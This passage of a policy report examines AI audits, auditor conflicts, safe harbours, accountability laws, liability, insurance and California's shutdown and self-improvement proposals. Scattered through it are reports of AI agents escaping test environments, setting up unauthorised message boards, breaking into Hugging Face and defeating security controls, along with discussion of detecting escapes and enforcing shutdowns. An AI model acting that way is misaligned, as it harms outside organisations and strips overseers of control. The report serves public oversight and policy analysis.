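3. A developer may then choose to have one of them audit it.
4. If someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability.

If an AI agent shut down a hospital's network and the hospital sued, the developer could show that an approved organisation had examined its safeguards and found them adequate. A court could count this in the developer's favour and still decide that the developer had been careless, for instance because it ignored a warning after the audit. If an audit gave complete protection, developers would have good reason to look for the most lenient organisation and do no more than it asked. Fewer developers would pay for an audit that counted for nothing in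 court.

An audit could also hurt a developer in court if it revealed a weakness that the developer failed to fix. Developers that expect a poor result may decline to be audited, so those that volunteer will probably be safer than average. A list of audited developers would then be weak evidence of how safe the rest of the industry is.

Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who conducts AI audits to join a state registry and meet standards for independence and reporting. Until then, an auditor that hasn't sought approval under SB 813 won't need to register, although developers may already be advertising its findings.

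Neither of California's two new AI laws requires developers to have an audit, according to Moses, though the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could give that impression. Only the registry is compulsory, and it applies to auditors. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to implement the laws faster and to recommend by 16 November whether verification should become mandatory.

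### When the audited company pays

Under a voluntary system, the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Companies hire their financial auditors in much the same way, sometimes with disastrous results. Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, both collapsed after frauds that their auditors had failed to stop. Brundage and colleagues treat these cases as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

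Frontier AI auditors could easily come to depend on a few clients, because there are so few frontier developers. If all clients pay equal fees, an accounting firm with 200 clients loses 0.5% of its income when one leaves, while an AI auditor with four loses 25%. Under that pressure, even honest staff may give the client the benefit of the doubt on a close question or leave an awkward subject out of the audit's scope.

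A developer can also benefit from honest disagreement among auditors. Suppose it consults five before signing a contract, and each has a 20% chance of taking a lenient view of its model. If their views are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will be lenient. The developer can then hire a lenient auditor, and the public will not learn that it consulted the other four.

Disclosing financial ties is the easiest remedy. It lets readers treat a report with more suspicion, although the auditor still has the same reason to please its client. Disclosure should cover both fees and other benefits, such as the free use of models that METR accepted from OpenAI.

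Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They want cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors. Under a two-year rule, for example, an engineer who left a developer could not audit it for two years, and someone who had audited it would have to wait as long before taking a job there. The waiting period removes the temptation to go easy on a future employer. It also keeps out the people with the most recent knowledge of how a company works, which is a drawback in a field with so few specialists.

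Other ways of paying auditors could weaken the link between their income and their verdicts. Developers might all pay into one fund, and an independent body could assign auditors and pay them from it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under the American executive order. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They do rely on the government, but that is a smaller problem when they assess whether a company's model can hack than when they assess whether the Pentagon's own use of AI is safe.

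Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It might also repeat a random sample of audits and compare the results, which would make lenient auditors easier to catch. Despite such supervision, financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest and with auditors who follow procedures but miss the larger problem. A new overseer for AI would also compete with auditors and developers for the same experts.

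### The case against compulsory audits

A law that forced every developer to use auditors might do more harm than good, even if the auditors were good. Part of an audit's cost is fixed, so audits tend to take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $2 million audit would take 0.02% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The law could therefore reduce competition for the largest companies, even if it was meant to restrain them.

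The supply of experts may be an even tighter limit. Suppose there are 60 qualified auditors in the world, and each audit occupies six of them for three months. Together they can complete 40 audits a year. If 15 developers each release five models a year and the law requires an audit of every model, 75 audits will be needed. Either developers will delay releases, or auditors will rush and firms will hire people who don't know what to look for. Audits could then turn into the box-ticking that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

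Audits can also reassure people too much. Financial auditors have long complained of an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems for hospitals have a serious flaw. If the hospitals' own checks miss 30% of the flawed systems, six go into use. If hospitals stopped checking systems that had passed an audit, and the audit missed 40% of the flawed ones, eight would go into use and patients would be worse off. If hospitals kept up their checks, and the checks and the audit missed flaws independently of each other, only two or three would go into use.

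These objections are mostly about how to design a law. Legislators could confine audits to the few most advanced developers, begin at AAL-1 and allow time to train more auditors. They could also require each report to state its assurance level in terms a hospital manager would understand. The risk of losing access to foreign models is harder to address through the law's design, although it shrinks if several countries adopt the same rules.

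Opponents can also point to successful voluntary testing. Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, grew because companies chose to pay for certification when customers avoided products without it. That works well when the buyer bears the risk, as with an electrical appliance that might catch fire. But a hospital that criminals use AI to attack may not be the developer's customer, so it can't protect itself by buying a safer model. Voluntary audits are therefore weakest against harm to outsiders, which makes up much of the risk to society.

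### Universities, charities and the right to test

Academic and non-profit evaluators often study subjects that public institutes and paying clients leave out, such as bias or how models treat people who speak less common languages. They can usually publish what they like if they test only a model's public version.

Outside evaluators have limited access to the systems they study. A university team can send a chatbot thousands of messages, but it can't see the developer's logs or know whether the company changed the model halfway through the study. Evaluators who want more access depend on the company's goodwill and sometimes on its money. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried testing each other's models. A rival has plenty of expertise and good reason to find faults, but it may be lenient because the other company will evaluate its models in return.

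Even testing a public product can be risky for the researcher. Finding out whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice means trying to get it to do so, which the company's terms of use may forbid. The company could close the researcher's account or sue, and laws against computer misuse might also apply, depending on the country and the test. A researcher who fears this may switch to a less risky subject, and the public won't learn what the abandoned study would have found.

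A *safe harbour* is a promise or law that protects people from such consequences if they follow certain rules. A developer can offer one by agreeing not to close accounts or sue over good-faith research. It can't promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges, so full protection needs legislation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that both developers and policymakers provide safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practices. Those could include using test accounts instead of real people's data, stopping after demonstrating a flaw, and telling the developer before publishing the details.

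They also want victims to have a remedy. Even expert evaluators acting in good faith can cause trouble, as happened during AISI's cyber tests. If a university's test agent escaped and damaged a hospital's network, the hospital should still be able to claim compensation from someone. A narrow safe harbour could protect the researchers from the developer whose model they tested while leaving the hospital's rights intact.

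This kind of protection would let more people look for problems, but it would not give them access to information the company keeps private. They would still need a data-access law, or an auditor with better access, to learn how many users a flaw had affected.

### What international bodies can compare

Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network of public institutes. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the EU. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as coordinator.

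The members can run the same test in several countries and compare the results. In July 2025 they held a joint exercise on testing AI agents, covering cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Such exercises can reveal whether a model's safeguards work as well in Japanese as in English, and how far a score depends on the evaluator. If two institutes give the same model the same tasks and get success rates of 30% and 50%, the likely causes include different tools, time limits and marking rules. Agreeing on these would make later results easier to compare.

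Some members can contribute much more than others. Japan's institute has had about 23 employees, and Australia's has a budget of A$29.9 million over four years. A small institute may find it more useful to adapt a shared test to its own language and hospitals than to repeat everything AISI does.

The network can't stop a release, order a developer to hand over a model or make a government publish its results. Each institute has only the powers that its own country or the EU gives it. The institutes' model tests also can't show whether Canada or South Korea would cope better with an AI-enabled attack.

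In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and produces a yearly summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. It can draw on work from countries outside the network and point out where no comparable data exist. It has no power of its own to test models, inspect companies or collect figures that a government withholds.

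Governments would need a treaty to create such powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies.

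## Holding developers and deployers to account

An evaluator may discover that a model can break into hospital networks, but it usually has no power to make the developer fix the problem, pay for the damage or withdraw the model. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens offers a way to examine the institutions that might have that power. He defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor*, such as a company, and a *forum*, such as a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

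Publishing a safety report is therefore only the first step. If a company reports that its safeguards catch 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, someone must be able to ask how it tested them, examine evidence the company did not select, and respond if the figure is wrong. The table applies Bovens's questions to four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Who explains | To whom | Evidence | Possible consequence |
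|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developer | The public and state agencies | Its safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model | European Commission | Documents and, on demand, access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
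| California's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI | A court | Documents and testimony that each side can demand | Court orders or payments, if the state wins |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employer that uses hiring software | Job applicants and the city | An independent bias audit | Up to $1,500 per violation |

A parliamentary committee can also be a forum. In October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told British MPs why they had left over safety concerns. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The MPs could embarrass the companies publicly but could not fine them or order them to change anything.

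### Published safety frameworks

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year;
- publish any important change within 30 days and justify it;
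- issue a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them;
- regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company.

The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote calls this approach "trust but verify" and explains the reasoning behind it. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

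So far, California relies more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they report. The Carnegie report concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also leaves the state to decide which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be. The people who know enough to advise on these decisions work in a small field and move between employers within it. Since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

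The level of detail in a company's promises matters because SB 53 punishes the company for breaking them. A developer that promises an outside test of every model and skips one has broken the law, while a developer that promises outside tests "where appropriate" and never commissions any probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer would advise both to promise less. California could counter this by requiring enough detail for an official to check each commitment against a record, such as the date of a test and the name of the tester.

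### Employees who report a danger

Outsiders may never learn that a company has ignored its framework unless an employee tells them. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

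These protections cover fewer people than supporters of the law had wanted. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who learns that managers cancelled a safety test to save money would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. That law would help if the company had promised the test in its framework, because skipping it would then be illegal. Otherwise, the accountant might have no protection.

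SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to the press, such as those who told Reuters about OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. One reason for the restriction is that a reporter might publish details that help an attacker. But a company could then rely on employees to stay silent even if its managers and the attorney general fail to act.

### Fines and orders

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum for one violation is $1 million. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in about 53 minutes. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum for the same company would be $300 million. If a proper safety test would delay a release and cost the developer $20 million, even a certain fine of $1 million would be cheaper than the test. With a $300 million fine, skipping the test would cost more on average than running it if the chance of having to pay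 were above about 7%.

The original bill gave California stronger tools. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The million-dollar limit on fines might matter less if a court treated every misleading statement as a separate violation. Publicity could hurt a company more than the fine, particularly if hospitals and banks stopped buying from it.

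In Europe, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, which may prompt an investigation. The Commission can order the provider to reduce a systemic risk only after its evaluation has found a serious and well-supported concern. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information can also be fined.

These powers nearly meet Bovens's full definition of accountability, but fines go into public funds, so a patient harmed by a faulty model would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

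### Liability and redress

British law makes it hard to get compensation for harm caused by AI, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to find faults. For example, a hospital might buy a chatbot under a contract that excludes the developer's liability. A patient harmed by the chatbot can sue the hospital, but the hospital may be unable to recover the money from the developer, even though the developer could have prevented the error.

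Many people can't challenge the use of AI in decisions about them because they don't know it was involved. They may be applicants whom a computer has rejected or workers whom it has flagged for discipline. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (UK Parliament, 2026) sets out a committee's recommendation for a duty to disclose and explain such uses. Everyone in the supply chain would also have to check for risks to human rights, with duties that depend on their role and the severity of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval before use, and a single independent regulator would receive complaints, monitor harm and punish wrongdoing.

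*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations in the report, among them a ban on very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. Officials would need to test a system's capabilities to enforce that ban, whereas to enforce a ban on software that infers people's emotions, they would mostly need to find out what the software does. The government had two months to reply, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed without any commitments.

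Victims who get to court still have to show that the AI system caused their injury. Civil courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 1,000 people in crisis would come to serious harm without a chatbot, and 15 would with one. If nothing else distinguishes the 15 cases, there is a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused any particular one. All 15 people could lose their cases, even though the chatbot caused five of the injuries. If 25 people came to harm instead, the chance would be 60% and all 25 might win. Claims that rest on statistics therefore depend on whether AI has more than doubled the usual rate of harm. A record of the conversation could make an individual case much stronger or weaker.

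The EU has tried to lighten the burden of proof. Its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the victim to prove. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, so it won't help someone who lost a job offer because of a biased score.

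### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can sue over danger to the public without waiting for victims to sue. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 131 days after the start of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's central allegation, that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

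Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack depends largely on what it had measured beforehand. The state could point out that, as OpenAI's researchers told METR, the company's models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI could reply that exchanging messages is very different from attacking another company. Internal records might settle this, for instance by showing how often agents had left their test environments before July, who received the figures and what they did about them.

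Court rules for exchanging evidence could give the state access that METR didn't have, since METR depended on what OpenAI agreed to provide. But cases like this can take years, and many end in a settlement before a judge decides what a careful developer should have done. A company that expects a lawsuit may also write less down. Legislators can limit this by requiring developers to keep test records whatever the results.

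### Insurance

An insurer has its own reasons to question a developer closely. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, an insurer would need to charge it $5 million a year, before costs and profit. If better containment of AI agents halved that chance, the premium could fall by $2.5 million a year, and the developer would save money if the containment cost less than that.

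Insurers can price cover for cars and factories because they have decades of claims to learn from. With AI, one analyst might put the chance of a $500 million loss at 0.1% and another at 5%, which would mean a premium of either $500,000 or $25 million. Some insurers would rather not take the risk. Verisk, a company that writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

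Another problem is that developers have too little financial reason to prevent accidents that cause more damage than they can pay for. A developer worth $5 billion that causes $100 billion in damage can pay for no more than 5% of it before going bankrupt. US law deals with this for nuclear power by requiring operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, in return for a limit on their liability. Frontier developers could share a similar fund, which would give them good reason to watch one another's safety practices, but also to keep quiet about faults that could cost them all money.

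Insurers respond to claims, so they would be slow to notice harms that nobody files a claim for. For example, if nurses lose skills because they rely on AI, hospitals cannot file a claim for that loss.

### A duty to measure that produced few measurements

New York City has tried requiring companies to measure harm from algorithms. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or screen job candidates. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias within the year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software in advance.

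The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by comparing selection rates in the same way as for loan approvals. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to fix the software or stop using it, whatever the ratio, but other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

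The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the legal definition. The city's rules cover software only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer can decide for itself that a manager's opinion counts for more, and doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law.

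Employers also have a legal reason not to publish their audits. A poor impact ratio could help a rejected candidate win a discrimination case, so an employer may prefer to risk a fine. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost about $546,000. But if the employer thinks it has only a 1% chance of being caught, the expected cost is about $5,500, which could well be less than an audit would cost. The published audits may show good ratios mainly because employers with bad results kept them private.

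The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city was enforcing the law. The audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline never reached the department. Officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

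Relying on complaints made little sense here because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. The city could instead require every large employer to declare whether it uses such software and, if it claims an exemption, to explain why. Inspectors could check a random sample of these declarations. The city would then know how many employers should have an audit and could compare that number with how many do.

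This problem is less likely to arise over which companies SB 53 covers, because computing power and revenue are fairly easy to check. But developers still decide whether a risk is "material", and a company that reports nothing may have had no serious incidents or may have classified serious ones as minor. California could reduce the doubt by requiring developers with nothing to report to sign a statement saying so, and by inspecting some of the records behind those statements.

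### Ten gaps in Britain's rules

*Guardrails for growth*, a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, covers most of the steps between finding a danger and acting on it. The committee wants the government, answering to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept. The table lists the ten gaps the committee identifies. The measurements illustrate what could trigger action once the government had closed each gap.

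| Gap | Measurement that could trigger action |
|---|---|
| No defined harms or acceptable risks | Estimated yearly chance of a stated harm, against a limit that Parliament has approved |
| No legal power to obtain models | Days between AISI's request for a model and full access |
| No independent check on safety claims | Difference between the developer's result and an outsider's on the same test |
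| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Escapes from the permitted environment per million agent runs |
| No required safety evidence before release | Success rate on dangerous tasks, with the testers' time and budget |
| No compulsory incident reports | Days from incident to detection, and from detection to report |
| No power to restrict or halt use | Rate of serious harm in use, or a confirmed breach of a release condition |
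| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | What the model can do after experts have removed its safeguards |
| Poor liability and redress | Share of injured people who receive a decision within a year |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Dismissals among employees who raised concerns, compared with similar colleagues |

Regulators need the eighth measurement before release because nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards. If experts can strip out the safeguards in two days and the model can then guide a novice through an attack, the regulator can learn very little from the developer's refusal rate. The seventh measurement can be made only after people have started using the model, and it requires usage data that Britain can't currently demand.

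Some of these figures could trigger action by mistake. A company that looks harder for escaped agents will find more of them, so a fixed limit on recorded escapes would punish good monitoring. A regulator could avoid this by planting test escapes and measuring what share the company detects. It could then estimate the true number of escapes and penalise poor detection separately.

The committee also considers five broader approaches: targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It concludes that none is enough alone. For example, a duty to prevent harm would cover dangers that nobody had listed in advance, but companies and courts would have to work out what it required. Targeted rules are clearer but go out of date sooner.

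Prime Minister Andy Burnham took up several of these themes on 30 November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces his four principles: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and developing AI for good while keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's cybersecurity centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Greater awareness could explain part of the increase, but the increase is large enough to justify checking quickly whether attacks themselves have risen.

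The principles did not commit the government to a new law. Within a week, the business secretary rejected compulsory independent tests. Developers could still agree to independent verification, but they could end the agreement if they disliked the verifier's questions.

### California's emergency shutdown proposal

The California government's recommendations go further. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) started this work in September, after revelations about attempts to make biological weapons with AI and about agents defeating security controls. The result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals. The measurements in the last column are again illustrations.

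| Proposal | What would change | Measurement that could trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | The state, not each company, sets the minimum safety standard | A test result below the standard |
| Independent oversight | Outside testing and verification continue through training, development and use | A fault that the developer missed or didn't report |
| Emergency shutdown | Companies prepare verified shutdown procedures, and the state can order them to act immediately | Evidence that a model is causing or about to cause severe harm and that other controls have failed |
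| Limits on recursive self-improvement | The state can cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors | How much of the research AI does without people, and how much faster research has become |

LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the proposed shutdown power as a kill switch. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar requirement. According to Moses, SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, and would also have required safety tests and yearly outside audits. Under the new proposal, the state could also order a shutdown itself.

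An official would need to weigh the danger against the damage from the shutdown, since hospitals and power companies may depend on the same model. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster if the model keeps running, *H* the harm it would cause, *r* the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. On expected harm alone, the official should act if:

p × r × H > C

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and a one-day shutdown would cost $200 million. If the shutdown would prevent all the harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 2%. If copies of the model are already running elsewhere and a shutdown would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to 4%. If hospitals had practised working without the model, a shutdown would cost less, so the state could justify one on weaker evidence. A society that gave extra weight to large disasters,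 as the Dutch line does, would also act at lower probabilities.

An order to stop a model also has to work, and inspectors could test this by measuring how long a company takes to stop every copy it runs, including those that customers reach through other cloud providers, and how many agents continue working afterwards. No company can stop the copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded. The state would also need to offer a quick appeal to a court, because stopping a widely used model by mistake could cause a good deal of harm.

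A cap on recursive self-improvement would be harder to enforce with today's measurements. If the state set the limit at a doubling of the pace of progress, METR's estimate for Anthropic would be too imprecise to show whether the company had exceeded it. The state could instead cap something it can observe, such as how long AI may train a new model without a person approving the next step. A company could meet that rule by having someone approve every step without reading it, so inspectors would also need to check how often reviewers objected.

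None of this is law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and California bills normally take effect the following January. According to Moses, a bill can take effect sooner if two-thirds vote for an urgency clause. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight on the first day of their new session in December.

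### The case against binding rules

Supporters of voluntary standards argue that companies can improve their own policies much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic, for example, was able to replace its capability levels when they proved ambiguous. A statute based on those levels might have required companies to keep reporting in a format that Anthropic itself had abandoned. However, Anthropic also used this freedom to reduce its commitments.

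Premature rules can also direct attention to the wrong thing. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. His objection had merit, because cheaper models soon reach the abilities of earlier large ones. In the EU, by contrast, the problem was that companies weren't yet able to prepare. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

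Compliance takes time and money that a company could spend on safety work. If a new law forces a developer to move five of its 20 safety researchers to paperwork, the developer loses a quarter of its safety research capacity unless it hires more people. That loss may be worth it if the paperwork reveals dangers the company would have missed, but not if officials file the reports without reading them. When legislators require such reports, they should therefore also fund the agency that receives them.

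These are good arguments for modest first steps, revenue thresholds and regular revision, and SB 53 has at least the first two. They have become less persuasive as arguments for doing nothing, because legislators now have evidence they lacked in 2024, including cases of agents breaking into other organisations' computers. Burnham said some people at leading AI companies had told him intervention was needed because they too were worried about the pace of progress. Large companies may benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals, so their support doesn't prove a particular rule is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the whole industry regards regulation as unworkable.

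### One national law or many state laws

Many companies that accept regulation would still prefer a single federal law. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If 20 states each required a slightly different report on every model, a developer with five releases a year would have to write 100 reports a year. Most would contain the same information, and engineers would have to check them all after each change.

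There is also a democratic argument for a national law. According to California's executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. When California regulates how these companies build models, it affects people in Ohio, who don't elect its legislature.

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act. States can try different rules and learn from the results, and so far the three laws resemble one another more than opponents of a "patchwork" feared. SB 53 allows California to accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict. The dispute is therefore more about what a national law would require of developers in exchange for removing state rules than about whether it would be convenient.

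Members of Congress have offered very different answers. The table lists four proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. The two Senate bills date from 2025, but the same Congress could still pass them at that point.

| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on state laws | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Create a federal framework for AI | Block laws specifically regulating model development for three years | Bipartisan discussion draft, not formally introduced |
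| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users | Override state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI | Discussion draft from March 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Require the most advanced developers to take part in federal testing before deployment | No general block on state laws | Senate bill from September 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Let people sue developers of defective AI systems under federal law | Allow states to give stronger protection | Senate bill from September 2025 |

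The first proposal could conflict with some of California's plans for testing and controlling AI development, according to Newsweek. If METR's recent trend continued, the length of task that AI can complete would double ten times during the proposal's three-year block, an increase of about a thousandfold. A federal regulator with the power to update its rules might keep up. But if the federal rules were weak, states could not compensate with their own until the block expired.

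The federal testing bill is the clearest about when it would apply, because developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced system. Those that didn't would face fines of at least $1 million a day, or at least $30 million for a month, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The liability bill would apply only after someone had been harmed and could show that a defect was responsible.

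The Justice Department has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Moses lists California's laws among its targets. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
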